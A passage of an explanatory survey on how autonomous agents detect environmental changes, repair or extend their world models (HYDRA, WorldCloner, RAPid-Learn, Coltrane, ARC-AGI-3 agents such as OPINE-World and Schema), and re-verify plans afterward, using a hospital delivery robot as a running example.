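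HYDRA was tested on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart that can move in any direction, playing a version of Angry Birds, and crafting a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft. It reportedly adapts quickly, with few interactions, to certain types of novelty.

The designers set each threshold by hand, according to how accurate they thought the model was. The pole-balancing model was fairly accurate, so its threshold is only 0.009. In the bird game, the score is 50 for every pig whose fate differs from the prediction, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. The threshold is 10, so a single wrong prediction about a pig exceeds it. But unless HYDRA sees an unknown object, it declares a novelty in this game only when a monitor has exceeded its threshold in more than three consecutive episodes. If a monitor had a 60 percent chance of exceeding its threshold in each episode after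 a real change, this would take about 17 episodes on average.

HYDRA's designers also choose which quantities it may repair. This choice is another closed-world assumption, because everything else in the model is assumed to be correct. If the braking figure is not one of those quantities, the search may change the model to use a higher starting speed instead, or find no adequate repair.

### Rules that split when they fail

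Unlike HYDRA, whose designers wrote its model, WorldCloner learns its own. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system learns rules that predict what each action will do, while a neural network chooses the actions.

Each rule has a range of situations, an action and an effect. For example, an agent on a grid might learn that "forward" moves it one square if it starts in columns 1 to 5. If it then hits a wall in column 3, the system splits the rule in two, for columns 1 to 2 and 4 to 5, and adds a rule that "forward" has no effect in column 3. When a rule predicts the right effect but its range is too narrow, the system widens the range.

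After training, WorldCloner stops learning and uses the rules it has learned to detect changes. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if one state leads to wrong predictions on more than two consecutive visits. It then resumes learning and can correct a rule from a single observation.

This could let the hospital robot learn a separate braking rule for the north corridor, because its vocabulary includes corridors. That rule would handle the wet floor better than a lower braking figure everywhere, but only until the cleaner moved on to the south corridor.

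Balloch and colleagues tested three changes in eight-by-eight grid worlds. They compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without a model, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of its world. The table shows how many steps each method needed in the changed world to get close to its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
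|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner clearly beat PPO each time, but it beat DreamerV2 only on the new shortcut. It also used less computation than DreamerV2. After the key changed, it updated its action-choosing network about 1.6 million times, compared with 382 million for DreamerV2. Three runs is a small sample, and the results for both systems varied widely when the key changed or the lava became deadly.

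WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but it takes a long time to adapt because its neural network has to learn new behaviour even when the rules are right. It speeds up this learning by using the rules to simulate 40 percent of the network's training experience. With more simulation than that, the agent did not fully recover its performance. A planner could use the corrected rule immediately, though it would still have to discover which key now opens the door.

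### Learning a way past a failed step

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning. The agent follows its plan until an action fails to have its expected effects. It then learns a routine to replace that action, while the planner still handles the rest of the task.

The test task was to craft a pogo stick on a 12-by-12 grid, using wood and rubber from trees. In one test, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to learn to spray water on it. The learner receives 1,000 points for reaching a state that has the effects of the failed action, or of a later step that makes the failed action unnecessary, provided the planner can finish the task from there. If it reaches such a state but has made the goal impossible, for example by wasting materials, it loses 350 points and the attempt ends. It loses one point for every other step. While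 exploring, the learner favours the failed action and any new actions, because these are likely to be relevant.

RAPid-Learn, using the best of three exploration strategies, adapted to the burning table in about 4,400 steps and then succeeded in 99 percent of tests. Two methods that adapted a previously trained network took about 167,000 and 790,000 steps. In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only by placing a tap next to a new kind of tree. RAPid-Learn adapted in about 28,500 steps, while the other two methods never adapted.

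These results show the benefit of relearning only one part of a task, but the simulator supplied every new action and identified every new object. The agent therefore already had a "spray" action when the table caught fire. A hospital robot would seldom be given this information. The tests were also fully observable and deterministic, and the method assumes that the planner can always find a plan.

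RAPid-Learn also does not repair the planner's model. When the agent reaches the same step again, it tries the old action first and runs the learned routine if that fails. Retrying is harmless if the old action does nothing, but a robot should not keep retrying an action that now injures someone.

Li and colleagues simulated a robot that learned to open doors on its way to a light switch. They reduced the learning problem further by having the learner consider only the object closest to the robot when it gets stuck. This works when a closed door blocks the robot, but it would not help the robot learn that a button at the reception desk opens the door.

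A newer approach uses a large language model to identify the action the planner lacks and write the reward that guides learning. It outperformed earlier methods in robotic tasks with continuous movement. The language model can save the robot many pointless attempts, but the robot still has to practise the action.

### Trying cheap repairs first

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, use RAPid-Learn as a last resort. Their agent tries simpler repairs first, in roughly this order:

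- If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects the action's description and replans.
- If an action has no effect at all, the agent tries it again in case the failure was a fluke.
- It then looks for a missing precondition. For example, an agent that can no longer break trees by hand knows that it must hold a tool to break other things, so it tries holding one.
- It tries other actions on the same object, or the same action on similar objects.
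- If nothing works, it learns a new routine by reinforcement learning.

Most of these repairs rearrange terms the agent already has. A hospital robot could use the third repair if ward 4's door stopped opening for it. The robot knows that the medicine store opens only when it shows its badge, so it could try the badge at ward 4.

An evaluation team tested the architecture on 288 novelties in the pogo-stick task, 72 of which it had concealed from the developers. Each test consisted of 50 crafting tasks, with the novelty introduced after the first 5 to 20. In 83 percent of the tests, the basic agent, which had no learned components, reported a change only after the novelty was introduced. It gave a false alarm in 3 percent. After the novelty was introduced, it completed 64 percent of its tasks.

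Better detection did not lead to better recovery. The developers added RAPid-Learn and a neural network that predicts how other characters will behave. Correct detection rose to 89 percent, but task completion fell slightly, to 62 percent. Completion was 67 percent with RAPid-Learn alone. The team ran each version only once, so these small differences may be partly due to chance.

The gap between detection and performance is clearer when the results are separated by type of novelty. When familiar characters behaved in new ways, the basic agent detected the change correctly in only 61 percent of tests but completed 94 percent of its tasks. When the whole environment changed, for example because wind pushed the agent about, it detected the change in 92 percent of tests but completed only 41 percent of its tasks. A designer who improves only detection may therefore gain little. Holder and colleagues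 reached a similar conclusion about DARPA's wider SAIL-ON programme, where performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection.

RAPid-Learn made a larger difference on four novelties that the developers had designed to defeat the other repairs. The agent completed 10 to 59 percent of its tasks with RAPid-Learn and at most 5 percent without it.

### The smallest change to a program

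Coltrane chooses between explanations by weighing their probabilities. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) wanted it to recognise important changes immediately and characterise them from limited observations. According to Holder and colleagues, it does this by probabilistic program synthesis, searching for small edits to a program that models its world. A probabilistic program includes random choices, so it can be used to calculate how likely a series of events is.

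One of Coltrane's test domains was the board game Monopoly, and a simplified example with a die shows the reasoning. Suppose the agent's program says that a die has six equally likely sides, but someone has replaced it with a die that shows only 1 to 5. Each roll has a probability of 1/6 under the original program and 1/5 under one edited to match the new die, so each roll makes the edit 1.2 times as plausible relative to the original. If the agent initially considers the edit 1,000 times less likely, it needs 38 rolls to prefer the edit, because 1.2³⁸ is about 1,020. If the new die always shows 1, each roll favours the corresponding edit by a factor of 6, so four rolls are enough from the same starting odds.

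This combines two steps of the repair loop by using the same calculation to test whether a mismatch is noise and which cause best explains it. It also adjusts the delay to the size of the change, which a rule such as "two signals in a row" does only indirectly. However, the result depends on starting odds that somebody has to choose.

Preferring small edits keeps the agent from inventing elaborate explanations for a few odd events, but the smallest edit may be wrong. In the mopped corridor, the smallest edit to the hospital robot's model is to lower its braking figure.

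After changing its program, Coltrane uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations to find promising moves. It also revises its rules of thumb for planning, since a strategy that worked in the original game may work poorly in the new one. Loyall and colleagues demonstrated the system on several changes to Monopoly and to VizDoom, an environment based on a first-person shooter.

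### What each system needs in advance

| System | What triggers a repair | What it changes | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | An unknown object, a wrong prediction or an unexpected reward | Selected quantities in its planning model | The model, the list of repairable quantities and the thresholds |
| WorldCloner | Repeated failures of a rule or in one state | Its rules, then its action-choosing network | Named features such as position and colour, and training in the unchanged world |
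| RAPid-Learn | An action without its expected effects | The routine for that action | A planning model, a list of new objects and actions, and somewhere safe to practise |
| Architecture of Goel and colleagues | A failed plan, a failed action or an unexpected state | Descriptions of actions, then routines | A model that predicts every normal interaction, and software that turns scenes into symbols |
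| Coltrane | Events that an edited program explains better | Its program and its planning rules of thumb | A probabilistic program of the domain |

HYDRA's approach seems the best fit for a machine whose parts wear in predictable ways, because engineers can list the quantities that drift and read the repair afterwards. RAPid-Learn can find solutions that nobody has described, but only where thousands of failed attempts are acceptable. All five were tested mainly in games or simulations, so there is little evidence of how any would perform on a machine in a building full of people.

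### Changes that cause no visible failure

An agent that detects changes only when its predictions fail cannot notice a change that doesn't affect the predictions it tests. In Balloch and colleagues' test, lava became safe to cross, but the old route still worked. WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps to react, and did so only because their behaviour varied a little. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava, because its model still predicted that lava was deadly and the agent never tested that prediction.

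Goel and colleagues found a similar gap with a rival character that had become willing to trade. In one version, the rival started acting like a trader, and the network that predicts behaviour quickly detected the change. In another, the rival behaved as usual until someone approached it to trade, and the network never detected the change.

Occasional exploration can help. If the hospital robot takes its second-best corridor on 5 percent of trips, it will discover that this corridor has become faster after about 20 trips on average. But this would not reveal the overflow ward, which the robot has no reason to visit. To notice that it is missing a ward, the robot needs an independent count to compare with its own. If the pharmacy issues 40 packages a day and the robot delivers only 30, the difference gives it a reason to investigate where the other ten went.

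### Several changes at once

Mohan and colleagues assume that at most one novelty occurs in a trial, that it begins between episodes and that it lasts. They justify this with an argument from diagnosis that if faults are independent, two at once are much rarer than one. But changes in a hospital are often related. A new cleaning contractor may bring wetter floors, different trolleys and new working hours on the same day.

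Repairs that need several changes are also harder to find. If HYDRA could raise or lower each of 20 quantities, it would have 40 basic changes to try and about 2.6 million (40⁴) sequences of four. Many of those sequences amount to the same repair, and a good search will skip most of the rest.

Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose the robot's brakes have weakened to 0.8 metres per second squared, and a weakened motor drives it at 0.89 metres per second instead of the 1 metre per second in its model. It will still stop in about 0.5 metres, as predicted. If a technician then fits a new motor, the stopping distance will rise to 0.625 metres, and the robot may attribute the error to the motor instead of the brakes.

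RAPid-Learn handled two simultaneous changes when each affected a different action. It needed an axe to break trees and water to put out the burning table, and it learned the two routines separately. It adapted in about 4,000 steps and then succeeded in 97 percent of tests. This result does not show that the method can separate two changes that affect the same action.

### Noisy sensing

The threshold calculation relied on a known false-alarm rate, but that rate can change outside the laboratory. Goel and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct images of the normal game and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. They chose a threshold using known novelties. At that threshold, the network wrongly flagged 19 percent of normal episodes in their own test set and about 30 percent in a second set prepared by an outside team. An agent that relied on this network alone gave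 a false alarm in 34 percent of full tests.

WorldCloner's ability to learn from one observation is a weakness when sensors are unreliable. Once an alarm has restarted its learning, a single misread position can create a false rule. The tests did not expose this problem because they used deterministic grid worlds that gave WorldCloner exact features. An agent with real sensors should keep a new rule provisional until further observations support it, although this makes learning somewhat slower.

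### Unsafe exploration

Many of these agents gather evidence by trying things. When HYDRA sees an unknown object in the bird game, it fires a bird at it, and in the crafting game it picks the object up. WorldCloner's agent can learn that lava has become deadly only by entering it, and its alarm rule requires at least two failures. These tactics are reasonable in a game that restarts, but they could be dangerous in a hospital, where the unknown object might be an oxygen line or a patient's drip stand.

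A designer can restrict experiments to actions that are safe under every explanation the robot is still considering. To test its brakes, the robot could make a slow stop in an empty service corridor with enough room to stop even if the brakes are as weak as the worst plausible estimate. This protects people only if the true cause is among those explanations, so the robot should also keep a generous safety margin.

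The robot can sometimes ask for information instead of running an experiment. Mohan and colleagues describe earlier repair methods that could query the true model, for example about whether a fact was a precondition of an action. HYDRA cannot make such queries and works only from observations. A hospital robot that has narrowed the cause of its long stops to the brakes or the speedometer can ask a technician to inspect both, and drive slowly until it gets an answer.

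## Learning concepts the model lacked

When the hospital robot's brakes wear down, it can repair its model because the model already has a number for braking. On a mopped floor, the same repair only makes the robot change that number back and forth. To predict its stops there, the robot needs a concept its designers left out.

### Signs that a concept is missing

Suppose the robot logs 20 stops from a speed of 1 metre per second, two on each of ten large floor tiles, a minute apart. Both stops take 0.5 metres on seven of the tiles and 1.25 metres on the other three, which a cleaner has just mopped. The model represents all 20 stops the same way, as braking from 1 metre per second in an unblocked corridor.

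One sign of a missing concept is that errors persist after every repair. In a log of 20 stops, a braking figure of 1 gives the wrong distance for six, a figure of 0.4 for the other 14, and a figure of 0.7 for all 20. A separate figure for each tile would fit the whole log but fail in the afternoon, when the wet tiles have dried and the cleaner has mopped others.

Another sign is that identical descriptions lead to different outcomes. In a deterministic world, this proves that the description omits something, but in a hospital it could also be chance. If each stop independently had a 30 percent chance of being long, the two stops on a tile would match (both long or both short) with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. All ten pairs would match with probability 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 percent, so chance is a poor explanation.

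The robot's model now allows any tile to be "slick", a property that lowers the braking figure to 0.4. The robot cannot sense slickness, but it can infer it from its first stop on a tile and use it to predict the second. It then predicts all ten second stops correctly, whereas with a fixed figure of 1 it gets three wrong.

The robot still can't predict its first stop on each slick tile. To do so, it has to learn when tiles become slick and how long they stay that way. If the robot finds from its log that tiles become slick behind the cleaner's trolley and stay slick for 20 minutes, it can slow down when it sees the trolley. If nothing it can sense correlates with slickness, it has to test the floor by braking gently before it picks up speed.

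### New predicates, actions and programs

Adding a term such as slick(Tile) to a logical model is called predicate invention. The equivalent in a statistical model is adding a hidden variable, whose value the agent infers from its effects. Both risk overfitting, because a robot that invented a new property for every unexpected stop could explain any log. A new term is worth keeping only if it also predicts observations it was not introduced to explain.

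A new concept may require a new action. On a slick floor, a robot moving at v metres per second needs a gap of v²/0.8 + 2v/0.4 metres to stop before meeting someone who approaches at 2 metres per second. At about 0.45 metres per second, the gap is 2.5 metres, the same as the robot needs at full speed on a dry floor. The robot could therefore add a "creep" action for slick tiles. A planner can use this action only if the robot also learns its preconditions and effects, which RAPid-Learn did not do when it learned routines to replace failed actions. Any new action must also be a combination of the robot's existing motor commands.

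Writing the whole model as a program makes both kinds of addition easier, because a program can define new variables and rules whenever it needs them. Here is the tile example in Python:

```
def predict_stop(tile, speed, slick):
    braking = 0.4 if tile in slick else 1.0
    return speed**2 / (2 * braking)

def update(tile, speed, distance, slick):
    if speed**2 / (2 * distance) < 0.7:
        slick.add(tile)
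    else:
        slick.discard(tile)
```

The first function predicts a stopping distance, and the second updates the set of slick tiles after each stop. A language model can write functions like these from a log, and the agent can check them by running them on every stop it has recorded. That check is necessary but weak, because a program that merely listed the past stops would also pass.

### Games without instructions

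The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions, including "undo" and clicking on a cell, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

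In the game ls20, the player has to change the shape of a key until it opens a door. The second level adds pellets that replenish the player's supply of moves, and the third makes the key's colour matter (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*). A model that predicted the first level perfectly may therefore lack a concept that the third requires.

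The score compares the player's actions with those of people seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline h for a level is the median action count of those who finished it. If an agent takes a actions, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Thinking and using tools do not count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck on level 4. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15 percent. Another rule prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on others.

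There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them. The Foundation showed how much this matters by hiring researchers to build harnesses (software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions) around three public games. With one of these harnesses, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but still scored 0 on a third. The official leaderboard therefore excludes public games.

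### From near zero to human efficiency

Early language models did very badly. On three private games from a 2025 preview, one language-model agent completed five levels, while an agent that acted at random completed six. A program by Rudakov and colleagues completed ten with the same number of actions. It kept a map of the screens it had seen and went to the nearest one with an untried action, without learning any rules.

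When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private games. In the next generation, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 later that month (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

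The early failure was partly due to forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a large improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol to keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long conversations. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both its standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter" with these two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. Memory does not explain all of the improvement, however, because scores with the standard harness also rose greatly within six months.

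At its maximum reasoning setting, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. In a separate setup where it could run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes and then added rules for combat and moving patrols, although nobody had given it those categories for that game. It checked its predictions against what happened.

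### OPINE-World looks for missing distinctions

Community researchers have built systems that make this process easier to inspect. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines a description of the game in ordinary language, a table of how often each action has had each effect, and an executable Python model. The description can include guesses that are too vague to program, such as "this colour may matter". An earlier system, WorldCoder, also wrote its model as a program, but somebody had to supply the symbols it used to describe a scene.

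OPINE-World directs exploration at errors in its own ontology, the kinds of object and property it uses to describe the game. An agent that only pursues its goal may never find such errors, because its plans cannot include a mechanism that its model has no term for. OPINE-World therefore groups its observations by object type, action and context, and calculates how mixed the outcomes in each group are:

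η = H(q)/log m

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, q is their estimated probabilities and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To estimate q, the system adds 1 to the count of each outcome so that a few observations never make it certain. For the hospital robot's 14 short and 6 long stops, the probabilities are 15/22 and 7/22, so η is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. The system would then look for a distinction that separates the outcomes. Dividing the stops by slickness lowers η to 0.34 for dry tiles and 0.54 for slick ones. Neither value is zero, because the robot has seen only a few stops of each kind.

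To decide what to try next, OPINE-World gives each group a priority:

1 − (count of the most common outcome)/(1 + number of observations)

The undivided stops get 0.33. After the division, dry tiles get 0.07 and slick tiles get 0.14, while an action the robot has never tried gets 1. The agent therefore favors untested actions and unexplained contradictions.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the model alone. Removing the table of effects and the exploration based on it lowered the score by about 20 points, so looking for missing distinctions helped, but most of the gain came from the rest of the system.

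### Schema tests every prediction

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model write each game's rules as a program. The program can carry information from one move to the next, so it can represent hidden properties. Schema reruns the program on the full history and reports every mismatch. It then uses the program to search for a plan without using up any moves in the game. As it carries out the plan, it compares each result with the prediction and drops the rest of the plan at the first error.

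On the public games, Schema scored 99.2 percent using only Claude Fable 5, compared with 58.7 percent for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Schema took 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline. An earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported almost the same score by a more generous method, in which a stronger model replayed the games with low scores and the better result counted.

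To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No checks against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

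The largest loss came from ignoring failed predictions during a plan. In the game ls20, for example, the agent assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice. Without the checks, it continued for 42 actions after the first mismatch, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. Checking against the whole history prevents the agent from accepting a revision that fits the current level but not earlier observations. In another game, one such revision improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the full history from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. The hospital robot makes the same error when it adopts the wet floor's braking figure everywhere.

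### The latest scores

Scores from different sets of games or different harnesses are not comparable. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this model scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness.

| Games | Conditions | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Official, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 97.7% |
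| Semi-private | Official, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% |
| Fully private | Competition, offline systems | Tufa Labs 72.6% |
| Public | Community, self-reported | Tycho 100%, Retrodict 99.9%, Schema 99.2%, baseline1 99.0% |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho and baseline1 build executable models of each game, while Retrodict requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent uses moves on it. All three use a similar method, which is some evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules, but scores on the semi-private games are much better evidence because developers cannot study those games.

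### From grids to hospital floors

These results show that an agent can go beyond the concepts its designers listed, but they are weaker evidence about robots. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and lack the complexity of the real world. The game also pauses while the agent thinks, and the agent sees every cell of the grid without noise.

OPINE-World assumes its environment is deterministic when it treats mixed outcomes as a sign of a missing distinction. Schema's strict checks would need some tolerance on a robot, because a robot's measurements never match its predictions exactly. The robot would keep inventing properties to explain noise if the tolerance were too small, and would miss a slightly slippery floor if it were too large. A robot may also lack any sensor that reveals the new property in time.

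Exploration is a larger problem. The ARC-AGI-3 score uses the number of actions as a rough measure of risk. This suits games where a mistake wastes only a few moves, but in a hospital one collision matters more than a hundred wasted trips. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games in which the player loses lives for wrong guesses. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema reduced the lives lost across 21 games from 96 to 34, but 34 would still be far too many if each were a robot hitting a patient.

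A hospital could use these methods more safely on data it already has. A language model could analyse the log of 20 stops, propose the "slick" property and test it on stops from other days, without making the robot brake on a wet floor. Until engineers had checked the proposal, the robot could drive everywhere at 0.45 metres per second, though its rounds would take more than twice as long.

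## Verifying an agent again after it changes its model

An agent that changes its model also changes what it may do. If the hospital robot lowers its braking figure from 1 to 0.8 because its brakes have worn, its engineers' proofs still apply only to a robot with a braking figure of 1. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, therefore assume that an agent needs new verification whenever a changed action alters its plans. They also suspect that some changes need no new proof, which would help when a full check takes longer than the robot can wait.

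### What carries over

Most proofs rely on only some of a model's assumptions. The guards on the robot's plans prevent it from starting down a corridor it believes to be blocked, however well it brakes, so the proof that it never does so still applies. The gap it must keep from people depends on braking, but Mitsch and colleagues proved their rule for any positive braking figure, so the robot only has to recalculate the gap. A requirement that 95 percent of deliveries succeed must be checked again, since a robot that keeps larger gaps will stop more often and may abandon more trips.

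Engineers can sort proofs in this way only if they recorded which assumptions each one used. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) lists this record-keeping among the challenges engineers still face. It also recommends dividing an agent into three layers: reactions such as steering, rules for normal situations, and principles for situations where the rules may not apply. A new braking figure would then belong to the reaction layer, and proofs about the rules would still hold if they did not depend on how quickly the robot stops.

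Some changes to a plan cannot break a guarantee about what the agent does. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) represents a plan as a set of states with transitions between them, each labelled with the actions that trigger it. If the agent deletes a transition or narrows its label, every sequence of actions it can still produce was already possible, so the earlier check covered it. If the agent adds a transition, it may produce sequences that the earlier check did not cover.

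An agent could keep all these guarantees by deleting every transition and doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that prevents conflicts by grounding all aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much traffic such a system must handle.

### Approving repairs in advance

While the robot is working, choosing among repairs that engineers have already verified takes the least computation. These repairs might cover braking figures of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, limits of two to five attempts per delivery, and the use of either or both corridors, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 versions of the robot. If the robot measured a braking figure of 0.75, it would use a version verified for 0.6. It could also switch between versions for 1 and 0.4 as floors got wet and dried, without waiting for a new proof each time.

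But the list of repairs is itself a closed world, and each new option multiplies its length. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, a later paper by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, considers approving repairs without listing them. The model checker would treat each action in a plan as a sequence of unspecified actions, up to some maximum length, and assume nothing about their effects. The proof would then cover any replacement within that length. But the checker would have to check many outcomes that could never happen, and programmers would have to write fail-safe plans for them. Stringer and colleagues expect this to produce an unwieldy number of states.

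### Checking a replacement action

If the robot needs a route that nobody approved, it can check whether the new actions meet the obligations of the action they replace. *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) defines those obligations for a whole plan. A plan has preconditions, a sequence of actions and postconditions. It is valid if, whenever its preconditions hold at the start, each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and the plan's postconditions hold at the end. An agent may replace an action if the new plan is valid with the same preconditions and postconditions as the old one.

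In one example, a simulated Mars rover can no longer drive from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. A planner replaces that move with a detour through waypoint 3 in all three of the rover's mission plans. The detour works, but in one mission it sends the rover back to waypoint 3 just after it has come from there.

Checking only the replaced action can miss a problem later in the plan. Suppose the hospital robot replaces its usual route to ward 3 with one through the kitchen yard. It still reaches ward 3, but its wheels are now dirty, and its next action, entering an isolation room, requires clean wheels. Stringer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their later system, which looks for a patch using only the failed action's description. They tested it on a patrol of five waypoints, varying the chance that each additional route was available and running each setting ten times. The system patched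 the plan in three runs when the chance was 10 percent, and in nine or ten when it was at least 50 percent. These figures show how often the system found a patch, not whether the patched plan kept its safety properties.

Even the check on the whole plan is reliable only if the action descriptions are correct and nothing else changes the world while the plan runs. It also doesn't cover requirements that apply throughout a journey. For example, a route through an operating theatre would satisfy the same postconditions as one along the north corridor. This is a reason to be cautious about Stringer and colleagues' hope that an agent can skip verification if the new action achieves what the old one did.

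### Putting new numbers into an old formula

Preconditions and postconditions cannot express a requirement such as "95 percent of deliveries succeed". Engineers can check this kind of requirement with a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from one state to another. In parametric model checking, they leave some of those probabilities as variables, and the checker produces a formula for the probability that a delivery succeeds. Software engineers such as Radu Calinescu and Antonio Filieri have worked on using these formulas while a system is running.

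Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use the example of a fruit-picking robot. It gets into position with probability a, and its attempt to pick the fruit then fails with probability f. After a failed attempt it starts again with probability r and otherwise gives up. The probability S of eventually picking the fruit is therefore a(1 − f) + a·f·r·S, which gives

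S = a(1 − f)/(1 − a·f·r)

With a = 0.95, f = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the robot succeeds 91.7 percent of the time. If f rises to 0.4, the robot can put the new value into the formula and find that its success rate has dropped to 86.6 percent.

Evaluating the formula takes a few arithmetic operations, but producing it can take much longer. *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (2018) and *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) are both about faster ways to produce it. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) explains that the method suits systems whose structure stays the same, because a new structure may need a new formula.

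Suppose the hospital robot must complete each delivery with probability at least 0.95 and may try twice. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two attempts are enough if p is at least 0.776. After a change in the hospital, the robot's estimate of p falls to 0.70, so two attempts give a success probability of only 0.91. A third raises this to 0.973. The robot can therefore meet the requirement by changing only the number of attempts in its plan, provided it has time for a third before the patient needs the insulin.

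That verdict treats 0.70 as exact. If the estimate comes from 14 successes in 20 attempts, the true value could easily be 0.6, and the probability of success within three attempts would then be 0.936. The table shows the probability that the robot meets the requirement, assuming every value of p was equally plausible before the robot collected any data.

| Attempts allowed | Smallest p that is enough | Result if p is 0.70 | Chance of meeting the requirement, 14 successes in 20 | Chance of meeting the requirement, 140 successes in 200 |
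|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.910 | 17% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.973 | 71% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.992 | 93% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.998 | 99% | Over 99% |

To be 95 percent sure, a hospital would have to allow five attempts on the smaller sample but only three on the larger one.

Old data can mislead the robot more than a small sample can. Gerasimou and Zhao describe the usual Bayesian update, which averages the old estimate and the new success rate, weighting each by its number of observations. Suppose the robot succeeded in 90 percent of 200 attempts before the change and in 14 of 20 since. The combined estimate is (180 + 14)/220 = 0.88, so the robot would conclude that two attempts are still enough. If the true rate is now 0.70, the estimate will stay above 0.776 for more than 300 further attempts. Once the robot has detected a change, it should give its old records much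 less weight.

The starting estimate is also hard to choose for a new system, because experts seldom know the probability of each transition. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, searches for transition probabilities that would produce observed figures, such as an 80 percent success rate over 200 missions. It then uses those probabilities to predict properties nobody has measured, such as energy use. EPIK runs before the system is deployed, so it improves the robot's starting estimate but does not identify later changes.

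The formula can also be wrong. Suppose ward 3 is locked for 10 percent of deliveries, making every attempt fail, and each attempt at the other deliveries succeeds with probability 0.778. First attempts still succeed 70 percent of the time, but the probability of success within three attempts is now only 0.89, and more attempts can't raise it above 0.90. The robot needs a model in which attempts at the same delivery can share a cause of failure. If it has no formula for that model, it can use statistical model checking, which estimates the probability by simulation. About 1,000 simulated deliveries would be enough to estimate a probability of 0.89 to within 0.02.

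### Running the model checker again

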